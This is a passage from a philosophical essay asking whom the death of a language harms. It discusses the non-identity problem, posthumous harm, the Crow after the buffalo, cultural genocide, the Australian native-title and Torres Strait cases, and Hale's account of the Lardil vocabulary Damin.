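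Nowak grants that a bilingual last speaker can still refuse and request things, so these objections are not decisive against him. His claim concerns finer distinctions, such as teasing a friend with a word whose sound and past use make it funny, and a hand over a plate does not replace that. Søgaard's objections do more to weaken the claim that the loss is grave. If a last speaker can still be witty, tender or rude through gesture, tone and a second language, he has lost some ways of being himself in company but kept many others.

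Another objection is that Nowak's argument would apply to any change in a language. Words constantly gain and lose associations, so every generation loses some speech acts that its parents could perform. Nowak accepts that all language change loses something of value, but denies that the losses are equally serious. He imagines a speaker of Multicultural London English, a dialect common among young Londoners, who meets someone at an event like the politician Jacob Rees-Mogg, known for his old-fashioned upper-class manner. He may miss many of her subtler word choices. But she has friends who understand them, she and he share most of their English, and each could learn the other's usage by listening, whereas García cannot find another Taushiro speaker however hard he tries.

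Davis raises a harder example when he asks whether we should weep for the passing of Chaucer's English, which he considers as different from any current language as many endangered ones are. By Nowak's standard, the change did little harm, because speakers at every stage had plenty of people who understood them. But modern English speakers are in much the same position as the great-grandchild. Like her, they can't perform some speech acts that their ancestors could, but they have a full language and many people to speak it with. If lacking the old language harms the great-grandchild by limiting what she can do, then lacking Chaucer's English harms every living English speaker.

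Modern English developed from Chaucer's, so its speakers have inherited many of his words and can learn to read him with some help. The great-grandchild, by contrast, may have inherited only a greeting and the names of some dishes. She has less access to her ancestors as a result, but can still say just as much to the people around her.

### A culture to choose from

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka identifies a different good that people may lose, a "societal culture". He means a community that lasts across generations, has a more or less complete set of institutions, occupies a territory, and shares a language and history. It gives people options for how to live and makes those options meaningful. Nowak illustrates this with someone deciding whether to work as a commercial fisher. The choice would be different in a society that reveres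 fishers, one that gives them no special regard, and one that considers fishing a great evil. Kymlicka thinks cultures matter because people cannot choose freely without them, not because cultures are valuable in themselves.

One objection, which Waldron's defense of mixed cultures supports, is that people need some culture but not necessarily their ancestors'. One reply is that changing cultures is very hard. The political philosopher Alan Patten, whom Nowak quotes, observes that a French speaker in Quebec can find an adequate range of options in French, whereas an Italian speaker in the United States must learn English. Some adults never learn a new language well, and if their own society breaks down, they may have too few options in either language. Nowak is more optimistic and thinks most adults can learn enough to live a fairly free life, though few ever match a native speaker. Either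 way, the difficulty doesn't apply to the great-grandchild, who was born after the change and grows up in the new culture.

The other reply concerns identity. Kymlicka argues that cultural membership affects how others see us, and that when others do not respect a culture, its members' dignity and self-respect are in danger. People may look down on the great-grandchild's origins long after her family has forgotten the language. But the harm then comes from their contempt, which she is likely to notice. Speaking the old language might give her some pride or give them another reason to look down on her.

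Kymlicka's argument covers the most generations when a community loses its own culture without gaining full access to another. Suppose schools teach the community's children badly in the majority language and employers refuse to hire them, while the old community no longer has work or authority to offer. When those children have children of their own, the next generation may grow up in the same position and regard its narrow choices as normal. It would be harmed without recognizing it, and the harm could last for generations, but only because the new culture serves these descendants badly. If descendants have good schooling and a wide choice of work, the argument applies to no one after the generation in transition.

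### The non-identity problem

Even if the old language could provide some good that nothing else could, the great-grandchild would not necessarily have had it if the community had kept the language, because she might never have been born.

Ellen, a hypothetical woman born in 1985, had a grandmother who grew up in a fishing village where everyone spoke the old language. In 1950 a factory opened in a nearby town and hired only English speakers. The grandmother learned English, took a job there and met a man from another district. They married and spoke English at home, and their son became Ellen's father. If the village had kept its language and its young people had stayed, the grandmother would have married a neighbor. She might have had grandchildren who spoke the old language, but Ellen would not have been one of them, because her father would never have existed.

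On the comparative account, the shift harmed Ellen only if she would have been better off without it. But she would not have existed without it, so if her life is worth living, it is hard to see how the shift left her worse off. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, named this the non-identity problem and discussed it at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nagel had already written that Beethoven's childlessness was no misfortune for the children he never had, and that anyone born substantially earlier than they actually were would have been someone else.

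The problem arises even if the grandparents would have met anyway. Suppose the villagers had learned English but also kept their own language, and the grandmother had met the same man at the same factory. The couple's daily life would still have differed in many small ways. A child conceived even a month later would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so been a different person. After two or three generations, hardly anyone in the village would be the same person as in the actual history.

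This rules out the claim that the shift of the 1950s harmed Ellen by depriving her of a language she would otherwise have spoken. It also rules out the claim that the shift benefited her by giving her a better education than she would otherwise have had. Defenders of language shift often point to the wider prospects of people born long afterwards. On the comparative account, even excellent prospects are not gains for these people unless existence itself counts as a benefit.

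The problem does not affect people who were already alive. The grandmother may have had a three-year-old brother in 1950 who would have grown up speaking the old language if the other children had kept using it. He would have been the same boy either way, so it makes sense to ask whether the change left him worse off. The problem rules out only the comparison between Ellen's life and a life she could never have had, so the village may still have lost something of value.

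### Fresh harms and thresholds

One way around the problem is to compare only the lives Ellen could have had after she was conceived. Nagel observes that several possible lives of one person can diverge from a common beginning. Suppose Ellen's grandmother looked after her every afternoon and spoke only English to her. Ellen would have been the same person if her grandmother had spoken the old language to her. If she would have been better off with both languages, her grandmother's choice harmed her, even if she never learned that there had been another language to speak. On this view, a new harm occurs in each childhood in which someone could pass on the language but does not.

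Whether Ellen would have been better off with the old language depends on what it would have added to her life and what she would have had to give up for it. The Finnish example shows that lacking a language is not enough to make someone worse off. But the old language, unlike Finnish, would have given her a fuller understanding of someone she loved and saw every day.

The argument also requires someone who can teach the child the language. Ellen's father grew up with only English, so he had no other language to pass on. His mother's decision to speak only English may have harmed him, but on the comparative account it did not harm Ellen, because if he had grown up with two languages, his life would have gone differently and he would probably have had different children. After the last speaker dies, a school might still teach the language from recordings. A child without those lessons would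 miss a few hours a week of a school subject, which is a much smaller loss than a native language.

The comparative account has the awkward result of attributing the harm to the wrong person. Perhaps the grandmother avoided the old language because teachers had beaten her for using it. The beatings happened before Ellen was conceived, and without them the grandmother would probably have lived differently and Ellen would not exist. The account therefore implies that the grandmother harmed Ellen and the teachers did not. The teachers still wronged the grandmother, and she may have been blameless in keeping the language from Ellen, since people can cause harm while doing their best. But an account of what Ellen lost seems incomplete if it leaves the teachers out.

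A threshold account avoids this by dropping the comparison. On this account, an event harms someone if it causes their life to fall below a level that everyone is owed. Suppose the factory could not operate without poisoning the town's water, and the poison damaged Ellen's brain before birth. She would not have existed if the factory had never opened, but it seems absurd to deny that opening it harmed her. The threshold account can explain why it did. It works best as an addition to the comparative account, because on its own it would imply that robbing a billionaire does not harm him as long as he has enough left.

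Applying the threshold to language requires deciding what everyone is owed. If people are owed full command of one language and a community to speak it with, Ellen has both. If they are owed the language of their ancestors, most people alive are below the threshold, since so many languages have vanished without a record. That alone does not refute the proposal, because Nagel thinks a misfortune everyone shares can still be a misfortune, as it would be if we were all bound to die after six months of agony. But everyone can see why agony is bad, while someone who says people are owed an ancestral language still has to explain what is bad about living without it.

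A more plausible minimum is being able to talk properly with the people who raise you. A child falls below it if her grandmother is raising her and she can follow only half of what her grandmother says. But everyone who raises a child born after the last speaker's death speaks that child's language, so she meets this minimum.

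## The view that the loss harms those who came before

Ellen's great-grandmother was already an adult when the factory opened in 1950, so the non-identity problem does not arise for her. If she lived into the 1980s, she may have spent her last years with almost nobody to joke or pray with in the language she knew best. If she died in 1951, she may have died happy, sure that her great-grandchildren would sing the songs she had taught her daughter. It is fairly easy to see how the change could harm her if she lived through it, but whether it could harm her if she died before it is much more controversial.

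### After the buffalo

*Radical Hope* (Lear, 2006) examines what it is like to outlive one's own way of life through the story of Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow. The Crow lived by hunting buffalo on the northern Plains of the United States until late in the nineteenth century, when, under heavy pressure, they gave up hunting and moved to a reservation. Plenty Coups told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, in the late 1920s. According to Critical Muslim's *last word radical hope*, Linderman could not get him to talk about anything that happened after the move. Plenty Coups said only that his people had lost heart when the buffalo disappeared, and added, "After this nothing happened."

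Lear proposed taking the remark more literally, although a great deal had happened by any ordinary measure and it would be natural to hear the remark as a sign of depression. The Crow won honor above all in war, which they needed to wage to hold their hunting grounds. In one of the greatest exploits, a warrior planted a stake called a coup stick in front of the enemy and then had to hold that spot or die there. Such an exploit is called a "coup" in English, and performing one was called "counting coup". On the reservation, with no buffalo to hunt and no wars between tribes, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but this no longer counted as anything.

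Lear compares two people who want a buffalo hamburger. One orders it in a restaurant but fails to get it because the last buffalo is dead. The other cannot even try to order one, because he finds himself in a future without restaurants, where nobody knows what ordering is.

The same thing happened to most of what the Crow did. Baker (2008) notes in *Vulnerabilities of Morality* that even cooking a meal had once mattered as preparation for hunting or fighting. People on the reservation could still work out how to find food or whether to send their children to school, but they had no conception of a good life that anyone could live. In his review of Lear's book for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Charles Taylor quotes a Crow woman: "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

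Taylor thinks people in modern societies underestimate this kind of loss because their lives have many separate parts. If classical concerts ended tomorrow, a violinist would lose what mattered most to her, but she could still be a good wife and an active member of her church. A Crow warrior's other roles depended on war, so once war ended, he might have a son but could not teach him to be a warrior.

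Language shift usually takes away less than this. The Crow language survived the loss of the buffalo, and people could still describe counting coup in fluent Crow long after anyone could do it. But a change of language can also leave someone unable to do what she was good at. Suppose a woman came from a village where people settled quarrels by trading improvised verses, and everyone feared hers. Once a clever verse no longer settled anything, she could not do what she used to do, even if she had a granddaughter who understood every word. Her loss differs from that of Nowak's last speaker, who has no one who can understand him.

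Lear's reading rests on a single remark. Nader Chokr, in a review also titled *Radical Hope*, points out that Lear was less concerned with what happened to the Crow than with what it would mean for the remark to be true. But the claim that such losses harm people does not depend on Lear's reading. People who live through them know what they had, and many are worse off without it. That harm is not undone if their great-grandchildren are content.

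### A hope without a definite object

Plenty Coups did not try to keep the old life going. As a boy he had reported a dream that foretold the end of that life and held up the chickadee as an example to follow. In Crow tradition this small bird was weak but wise, because it listened to others and learned from their successes and failures. Because of the dream, he led the Crow into farming and into an alliance with the United States against the Sioux and other rivals. He never fully trusted the government. He urged young Crow to go to university and learn what white Americans knew, so that white Americans could not use that knowledge to oppress them. He also led delegations to Washington that helped the tribe keep control of large territories.

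Lear calls Plenty Coups's attitude radical hope, meaning hope for something good that one does not yet have the concepts to describe. Plenty Coups could not know what courage would mean for a Crow farmer or lawyer, but he hoped it would mean something.

The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it dishonorable to cooperate with the government. Lear declined to choose between the two men, though Taylor thinks Lear's account favors Plenty Coups, who saw the situation more clearly. Chokr is less sure and asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow. Keeping the land was a success, but whether the Crow remained Crow depends on what counts as Crow life, which Plenty Coups had left for later generations to work out.

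### Interests that outlive a person

On the account that the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gives in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), later events could harm the woman who died in 1951, even though she never had to live a life she did not understand. Feinberg defines harm as the invasion of an interest, and says that a person has an interest in something when she has a stake in how it turns out. He distinguishes the fulfilment of a want, which happens when the wanted thing comes about, from satisfaction, the pleasant feeling that normally follows when the person believes it has. He thinks people care mainly about fulfilment. A mother who wants her son to be safe, for example, wants more than the feeling that he is. The dead can feel no further satisfaction, but later events can still fulfil or thwart what they wanted.

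Most interests die with their owner, including her interest in her own enjoyment. Feinberg thinks that others survive "in a manner of speaking", such as her interest in her reputation or in how her children fare. He supports this with three versions of a story about a man who devotes thirty years to building an institution:

- The institution collapses a month before he dies. His friends hide the news, and he dies contented.
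- It flourishes until his death and begins to fail a month later.
- It fails after his death because people who had made him solemn promises break them and spread lies about him.

Most people would agree that the hidden collapse harmed him. Feinberg sees no relevant difference if it happens after his death, since he never learns of it in either case. In the version with the broken promises, someone has clearly been betrayed, and it is hard to say who if not the dead man.

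Language shift can follow the same pattern. A widow's children might speak the old language when they visit her but secretly raise her grandchildren in English far away. Or they might switch to English a month after her funeral. If the secret switch was bad for her, it is hard to see why waiting until after her death would have made it harmless.

The standard objection is that after the funeral, nobody is left for the switch to harm. The philosopher Ernest Partridge thought it absurd to say "We owe X to P, and there is no P", which appears in *The interests of the dead*. Feinberg answers that the harm falls on the interest itself, and that we can ascribe it to the dead person just as we charge debts to an estate. The comparison is weak. An estate has living creditors and heirs, whereas a thwarted interest seems to matter only because it is somebody's.

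George Pitcher gave a better answer in 1984. He thought the victim is the person who was once alive, as Hauskeller (2017) explains in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. One of his examples is the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. If a genetic condition had made William's early death inevitable, Berkeley would have had the misfortune, throughout William's life, of having a son who was going to die young. This would have been true whether or not Berkeley knew, and even if he had died first. Similarly, when Ellen's great-grandmother sang with her daughter in 1950, she already had the misfortune that the songs were going to die out.

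Harming people after their death can seem to require affecting the past, and Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* compares it to hitting one's great-grandfather on the nose from decades away. But Pitcher denies that the later event causes anything earlier. In his view, it only makes something true of the earlier time. For example, the start of another war in 1939 made the war that began in 1914 the first of two world wars, without changing anything that had happened in the trenches.

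Hauskeller objects that if the future is open, it cannot already be true that something is going to happen. Berkeley's case avoids this objection because William's death was supposedly inevitable, but most languages might have survived. The example of the two wars suggests that the objection is not fatal, since a later event can make a new description of an earlier one true. But it also suggests that Pitcher has proved little, because being the first of two did not make the earlier war any worse. Pitcher still needs to explain why a hope that fails after someone's death makes her life worse.

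Hauskeller also objects that on Pitcher's view the value of a life is never settled. Suppose someone destroys a dead philosopher's masterpiece, a copy turns up two hundred years later, and after a thousand years everyone has forgotten him again. His life would go from bad to good and back to bad. Likewise, if a descendant learned the old woman's songs from a recording in 2091, the old woman's life would improve 140 years after she died. And since no language lasts forever, anyone who hoped hers would was bound to be harmed. Posthumous harm is more plausible when the hope was more modest, such as that her grandchildren would learn the songs.

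Hauskeller thinks that breaking a promise to the dead wrongs them without harming them. He says the same of a husband who never discovers his wife's affair, so he also rejects Nagel's claim that a secret betrayal is a misfortune. Anyone who agrees with Nagel about the living will find it harder to dismiss Feinberg and Pitcher's view that the dead can be harmed.

### Hopes that people take for granted

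On Feinberg's account, the shift harmed the old woman only if she had a stake in the future of her language. But she may never have wondered whether her descendants would speak it. According to Chokr, Lear thought every culture has a "blind spot" in that it cannot conceive of its own end.

A thought experiment in *Death and the Afterlife*, by the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, suggests how people can have a stake in something they take for granted. He asks readers to suppose they will live out their natural lives, but the earth and everyone on it will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Few people plan their lives around the survival of humanity, yet the news would appall most of them, and a cancer researcher might see little point in continuing their work. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Scheffler concludes that people generally want the things they value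 to last. He thinks the projects most at risk are those that may not succeed until the distant future.

By this test, a woman who never thought about the future of her language may still have cared about it a great deal. If someone had told her in 1950 that the language was about to die out, she might have lost the will to teach her daughter the songs. But nobody told her, so the songs remained meaningful to her as long as she lived. The loss of meaning that Scheffler describes happens to people who know what is coming, as Plenty Coups did.

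Language shift also threatens far fewer projects than the end of the world does. An article from IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, notes that on Scheffler's view future people can give value to our lives without being closely related to us. So English-speaking strangers can give value to a village doctor's work just as well as her descendants could. Works such as a poem full of puns are exceptions because they need readers who know the language.

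### Fairness between generations

The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson's argument for duties to ancestors would work even if nobody can harm the dead. In *Intergenerational Justice* she discusses "lifetime-transcending interests", which concern things that happened before a person was born or will happen after she dies. Most people have such interests. For example, they want their heirs to receive what they leave them, and they want nobody to slander them after they die. If they think their successors ought to respect these wishes, fairness requires them to respect their predecessors' similar wishes. According to the University of Notre Dame teaching site God and the Good Life, which summarizes one of her papers, Thompson also thinks of individuals as members of a community that includes past and future people.

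Partridge denied that the dead have interests, but he reached a similar conclusion by appealing more to self-interest. Alfred Nobel might never have endowed his prizes if he had expected people to ignore his will, so everyone who wants to leave something behind has a reason to support the practice of honoring wills.

Neither argument shows that language shift wrongs anyone. A child who stops speaking the old language has not broken a promise or overturned a will. At most, fairness requires her to take her ancestors' hopes into account, and that is difficult when they hoped for the shift or for something she rejects.

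### When the ancestors wanted the change

If the Dahalo father's grandchildren speak only Swahili and do well, he may have gotten exactly what he hoped for. On Feinberg's account, the shift benefited him, and it would be strange to honor him by reviving Dahalo. Any loss fell on someone else, perhaps on his people as a collective.

But parents can want a child to have the benefits of a new language without wanting the old one to disappear. Plenty Coups wanted young Crow to have a university education so that the Crow could defend themselves and keep their country. If the universities had left them with no interest in being Crow, their education would not have served his purpose. Feinberg also says that well-considered wants are the ones that matter. Some parents kept their language from their children because they feared it would spoil the children's English. If that fear was mistaken, the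 parents might have wanted both languages had they known better, and the shift may have thwarted their deeper hopes.

### When descendants have good reason to refuse

The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, wrote that women had danced wearing scalps and that the Sun Dance had been a prayer for revenge. A warrior in the period he described may have fervently hoped that his great-grandsons would raid the Sioux. On Feinberg's account, peace thwarted his hope and so harmed him. A defender can accept this conclusion, which seems absurd, by saying that the harm was justified, as it is when the police stop a burglar. The warrior's hope counts for something, but far less than the lives of the people his great-grandsons would have killed.

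That answer works less well when no outsider is at risk. Suppose Ellen's great-grandmother wanted all her female descendants to marry men from the village. If that wish counts even slightly against Ellen marrying anyone else, Ellen has to weigh it against her own happiness. Ellen also has seven other great-grandparents, whose wishes may conflict.

Feinberg's examples suggest a way to limit such claims. He thinks a parent's interest in her children's well-being survives her death, and that swindlers would defeat it by cheating the children of their inheritance. A wish to control how they live is different and may even conflict with their well-being. Thompson's appeal to fairness supports a similar limit. People can demand from their successors only what they would grant to their predecessors, and few would let a dead great-grandparent decide whom they marry or what language they speak at home.

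Ancestors have also had a good deal of influence already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power between living people and those who come later, since the living can shape both the desires and the circumstances of their successors. Ellen's great-grandmother helped to decide what her daughter learned. A right to be obeyed would extend her control to adults who never agreed to it, and would fix her wishes as they stood in 1951, though she might have changed her mind if she had lived to meet Ellen.

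Her hopes still give Ellen a reason to do things that take little effort, such as copying an old tape of the songs before it decays. They might also be enough to persuade a parent who is unsure about sending a child to weekend language classes. They are not a good enough reason to raise a child in a language that would cut her off from school and friends, because the child would be harmed and the old woman would never know. Lear wrote in an essay for The Point that "being remembered, mourned, honored is a persisting good", and Ellen can remember, mourn and honor her in English.

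Descendants can also defeat an ancestor's hopes more easily when those hopes are specific. If the old woman wanted Ellen's generation to sing her songs in the old language and nobody does, her hope has failed. Plenty Coups left open what Crow life would become, so a Crow lawyer who works in English to defend the tribe's land may fulfill much of what he hoped for.

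## The view that the loss falls on a people or on the world

When Plenty Coups went to Washington to defend Crow land, he represented a people that had existed long before him and still exists. If the end of the old life harmed the Crow as a people, the victim is still here, even though everyone who grieved has died.

Treating a people as the victim, rather than its individual members, avoids the non-identity problem. Ellen would not exist if her grandmother's village had kept its language, but the village would still exist, with different inhabitants. We can therefore ask whether the village is worse off than it would have been, even though the comparison fails for Ellen.

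Another view is that when a language dies, the world may lose something of value even if no person and no people is worse off. The phrase "a loss to humanity" can describe both views, but they differ in some cases. A people might be harmed by losing a language that nobody else finds interesting. A remarkable language might also be worth mourning even though its speakers were happy to join another people.

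### Lemkin and the destruction of groups

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who escaped to the United States during the Second World War, coined the word "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He used it for mass killing and also for an occupier's destruction of a nation by attacking the foundations of its life, such as its institutions, economy, religion and language, and then imposing its own way of life. One of his examples was a German decree of 1940 that made German the only language of instruction in Luxembourg's schools.

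Lemkin was one of three experts who advised the United Nations on its first draft of a genocide convention, in 1947. The draft covered cultural genocide as well as physical and biological genocide, and the cultural acts included banning a group's language even in private conversation. The other two experts thought that including cultural genocide stretched the concept of genocide too far. Lemkin replied that he meant drastic methods intended to make a group's cultural life disappear quickly and completely, not moderate pressure to assimilate.

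In October 1948 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 25 to 16 to leave cultural genocide out of the Genocide Convention. Denmark's delegate thought it showed no sense of proportion to put gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same convention. Some other delegates worried about their own countries' policies of assimilating minorities. The committee kept one act that Lemkin's side had counted as cultural, the forcible transfer of children to another group. The final convention defines genocide as requiring an intent to destroy a group "as such", but every act it lists is done to the group's members.

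The vote settled what states were willing to treat as an international crime, but not whether losing a culture can harm a people. Lemkin's own category also required deliberate destruction, and no one sent two teenagers to school in order to destroy the Dahalo. But if a people can cease to exist while all its members survive, as Lemkin believed, that can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

### Social death

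In "Genocide and Social Death" (2003), the American philosopher Claudia Card tried to explain why destroying a group is so bad. She argued that people's lives get much of their meaning from relationships with their contemporaries and with earlier and later generations. She called this social vitality and its loss social death, a term she took from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who had used it to describe slavery. Patterson also wrote of "natal alienation", the condition of slaves whose owners recognized none of their ties to parents, ancestors or children. Card thought the descendants of people who survive a genocide could be in a similar position, unable to build on the traditions, languages and projects of earlier generations.

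Card's is one of the few accounts of harm that seem to describe the great-grandchild directly. She cannot build on what her ancestors did in their language, however she feels about it. But the slaves Patterson describes had no recognized place in any line of descent, whereas she has parents who raised her in their own language and a community whose traditions she can continue. She has lost touch with some of her ancestors, but she is not socially dead. Card's account fits better where the majority took a people's children from their families and then refused to accept them as equals.

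Card also holds that social death is terrible because of what it does to the individuals who undergo it, so her account gives no reason to think that the group suffers something further.

### When a culture continues and when it ends

A people can be the victim of losing its culture only if losing a culture differs from changing it, and that difference is hard to define. Quebec in 1950 was a devout society in which the Catholic Church ran most French-language schools, and twenty years later it was largely secular. If a culture consists of shared beliefs and customs, Quebec's came close to ending in the 1960s, although most Quebecers would say that it changed. If it consists of whatever people who call themselves Quebecers do, it can't end as long as anyone calls themselves a Quebecer.

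Alan Patten proposed a solution in *Equal Recognition* (2014). On his account, the members of a culture were all formed by the same institutions and practices, such as families, schools, churches and the media, and these differed from the ones that formed other people. The culture continues as long as people it formed control the institutions that form the next generation. It weakens or ends as that control passes to outsiders. By this standard, Quebec's culture continued because Quebecers themselves took control of the schools from the Church.

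On this account, a culture can survive a change of language. If the council in Ellen's village had run the school, decided that English would serve the children better, and hired villagers to teach it, the village's culture would have continued in English. If the county had instead closed the school and sent the children to one in town, the culture might have been ending even while the children still spoke the old language at home.

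Most language shift falls between these cases. Ellen's grandmother grew up in the village and chose which language to speak to her son, but she chose it because of a factory owner's hiring policy, and strangers may have run her son's school. She shared control over his upbringing with them. Patten accepts that continuity comes in degrees, so he can say that the village's culture faded without saying when it ended. That seems right, but then the village has no clear event to complain about.

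Patten argues that a state owes the cultures within it fair treatment, which does not guarantee that they will survive. In his view, a culture can disappear without injustice if its members have a fair chance to keep it going and too few of them want to.

### The price of cultural loss at Timber Creek

Australian judges have put a monetary value on a people's loss. In *Northern Territory v Mr A. Griffiths (deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), the High Court of Australia decided what the Northern Territory owed the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples, whose country includes the small town of Timber Creek. Between 1980 and 1996, the Territory had granted leases and built public works on about 127 hectares there. These acts extinguished or impaired the peoples' native title, the rights in land that they held under their own traditional laws. The court awarded A$320,250 for economic loss, A$910,100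 in interest, and A$1.3 million for what it called cultural loss. The federal government had argued that the award for cultural loss should be about A$230,000.

One of the works was a set of water tanks on the path of the Dingo Dreaming, an ancestral being who the peoples believe traveled through the area and brought a system of trade. An elder testified that the tanks gave him a feeling that anthropologists compared to the English "gut wrenching". He and another elder also described a causeway that had put a Dingo site under water. Young men learn the Dingo's story at initiation, and the elders found it hard to teach when nobody could see the place. The peoples could not claim for the causeway, but the judges used it to show how damage to land could affect what one generation passed to the next.

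The majority held that cultural loss is "not just about hurt feelings", although strong feelings can be evidence of how great the loss is. They compared the land and the beliefs about it to a single large painting in which each lease or building punched a hole. The damage depended on how the holes affected the whole painting.

Justice James Edelman, who wrote separately, said that cultural loss was not a measure of anyone's mental state. He compared it to an earlier case in which a man had been left permanently unconscious. The man could feel no distress, but the court still awarded him damages for losing the ordinary pleasures of life, which is close to Nagel's claim about the man with the brain injury. The award was only moderate, however, because the unconscious man could not experience what he had lost.

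The federal government objected that the award covered descendants who would be born after the native title had gone and so had never held it. The High Court rejected this because the claimant was a group whose membership changes as members die and others are born, and the group's loss was "permanent and intergenerational". Nobody had to work out which descendants would have existed if the Territory had never built the tanks. All the parties agreed that the award should not depend on the size of the group.

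The ruling is weaker evidence that a people has a welfare of its own. The Native Title Act required compensation for the holders of communal rights, so the judges did not need to decide what ultimately makes a group's loss matter. Courts also award damages to companies, which feel nothing and whose losses matter because of their effects on people. The award is also an imprecise measure of the loss. The trial judge called the assessment essentially intuitive, and the High Court asked whether Australians would accept the result as fair. Edelman calculated that the economic and cultural awards together came to A$658,631 in 1994 values, slightly more than the A$640,500 that ordinary freehold title to the same land was worth. He considered the award conservative, given how much the land meant to the claimants.

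The law also gives less compensation to peoples who had already lost more. The majority said that an award should be smaller where development had weakened a people's connection to the land before the act in question. This is reasonable, because the government should pay for the damage a particular act caused. But a people that suffers a long series of losses may receive little for the last one, and a people whose tradition has lapsed may receive nothing. In 2002 the same court upheld the rejection of a native title claim by the Yorta Yorta people of southeastern Australia because their ancestors had stopped observing their traditional laws and customs in the nineteenth century. Australian law can therefore compensate a people for a loss that some of its future members will not feel, but only if enough of the tradition survives to support a claim.

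Later cases have followed the Timber Creek approach. Gilbert + Tobin's *Native title compensation in a mining context* (2026) lists two from 2026, one about McArthur River and one that the Yindjibarndi people brought over a mining project in Western Australia. It also describes an emerging practice of assessing economic and cultural loss separately.

### Torres Strait custom

Without a statute like the Native Title Act, a people may have no way to recover damages for the same kind of loss. Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai, leaders from two low-lying islands between Australia and Papua New Guinea, sued the Australian government for negligence over climate change. They argued that the government's weak emissions targets had contributed to the loss of Ailan Kastom, the customs and beliefs by which Torres Strait Islanders live. Pabai told the court that if his island went under water, "I will become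 nobody."

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), Justice Michael Wigney accepted much of the Islanders' account. Floods had damaged burial grounds, turtles and dugongs had become scarce, and changing seasons were making it harder for elders to pass on what they knew. He found that the Islanders had collectively suffered a loss of fulfilment of Ailan Kastom.

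The Islanders still lost the case. Wigney held that the government owed them no duty of care when it set emissions targets, and that the evidence did not show that its targets had materially contributed to the harm. He found as a fact that they had lost culture, but he could not award money for it because Australian negligence law does not currently recognize the loss of culture as damage, whether to a person or to a community. According to *Turning the tides*, a commentary by the law firm HopgoodGanim, he considered that a single judge could not create a new category of damage.

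Pabai and Kabai appealed, and the Full Federal Court began a four-day hearing in Melbourne on 28 July 2026. National Indigenous Times' *Traditional Owners continue fight for climate justice in Torres Strait* reported that the issues included whether Australian law can compensate cultural harm. The Australian Climate Case's campaign page, *Stand with Uncle Paul and Uncle Pabai*, still described the appeal as under way on 2 December 2026.

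### Can a people be worse off?

Many philosophers hold that a group can be worse off only insofar as its members are. A people has no experiences, so nothing can hurt or please it. When someone says a mine's closing was bad for a town, they usually mean it was bad for the people who live there.

Defenders of the group view can answer that some things belong to a group and to none of its members. If half the players leave an orchestra, it loses the ability to perform symphonies, which no player had alone. A language is similar, since it takes more than one person to hold a conversation. But this shows only that a group can lose something its members did not have individually. If the remaining players and their audience prefer quartets, it is hard to say for whose sake anyone should regret losing the symphonies.

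If the members of a chess club gradually took up bridge, enjoyed it more and let the club lapse, hardly anyone would call the club a victim. Many people would feel differently about a nation whose members gradually and just as contentedly became part of another. They may be concerned partly for the nation's dead, if the dead can be harmed, and partly for its songs and stories. Neither explanation requires the nation itself to have a welfare.

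A government can still wrong a people. If it breaks a treaty with the Crow, it wrongs the Crow even after everyone alive at the signing has died, and the present members can demand a remedy. A group can hold rights without having feelings, just as a company can own a building. The Timber Creek award supports only this point. The two peoples held rights under their own law, the Territory extinguished those rights, and it had to pay for them whether or not every later member would mind.

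An appeal to rights helps less when speakers themselves choose to give up a language. If the Dahalo now speak Swahili because hundreds of parents each decided not to pass on Dahalo, the Dahalo as a people could complain only if they had a right that their own members go on speaking it. Few people would accept such a right, because it would let the group oblige its children to speak the language.

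### Languages as intellectual wealth

People who find the end of Dahalo sad may think the language was worth having in the world, without thinking of the Dahalo people at all. Their claim is about impersonal value, the value something has apart from any benefit to anyone.

*Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992) is the collection of essays to which Ladefoged replied. In the introduction, Ken Hale, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described language loss as part of a wider loss of cultural and intellectual diversity, and compared it to the loss of plants and animals. He acknowledged that languages had always disappeared, but thought that before large states and empires, this had usually happened in small multilingual communities whose languages first grew more alike. In modern times, he thought, dominant languages simply overwhelmed the others.

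In *Resisting Language Loss*, Hale argues that diversity matters because a principal human purpose is to use the mind as fully as possible in creating "intellectual wealth", and people with different languages and cultures explore more ways of doing so. His main example is Damin, a special vocabulary of the Lardil people of Mornington Island, in northern Australia. Men learned it at an advanced stage of initiation. They then had to use it instead of ordinary Lardil with the people who had helped initiate them, until they had repaid that help.

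Damin used Lardil grammar but replaced every Lardil word. It had fewer than 200 words, which a person could in principle learn in a day, yet speakers could express almost any idea because the words were extremely abstract. Lardil has 19 personal pronouns. Damin had two words in their place, one for any person or group that included the speaker and one for any that did not. It also had one word for the present and another for every other time, so the same word could mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow". Its sounds included clicks, which no other Australian language has. Missionaries banned initiation early in the twentieth century, and by 1960 only a few of the men who had learned Damin were alive.

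Part of Hale's argument concerns Damin's benefits to people. The Lardil took pleasure in it, and linguists learned from it. Whether it also had impersonal value depends on whether its disappearance would still have been a pity if nobody would ever have used or studied it again. Someone who admires Damin for its ingenuity may well say yes, since it would have been just as ingenious if no outsider had ever heard of it. Others will reply that an ingenious thing nobody will ever enjoy is of no use to anyone, so its loss would not be a pity. It is hard to see what argument could move either side.

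### The comparison with species

Søgaard compares the death of a language to the loss of a species because something that developed gradually and passed through hundreds of generations is gone for good. He adds that many people consider languages greater achievements than Machu Picchu or the Great Wall of China.

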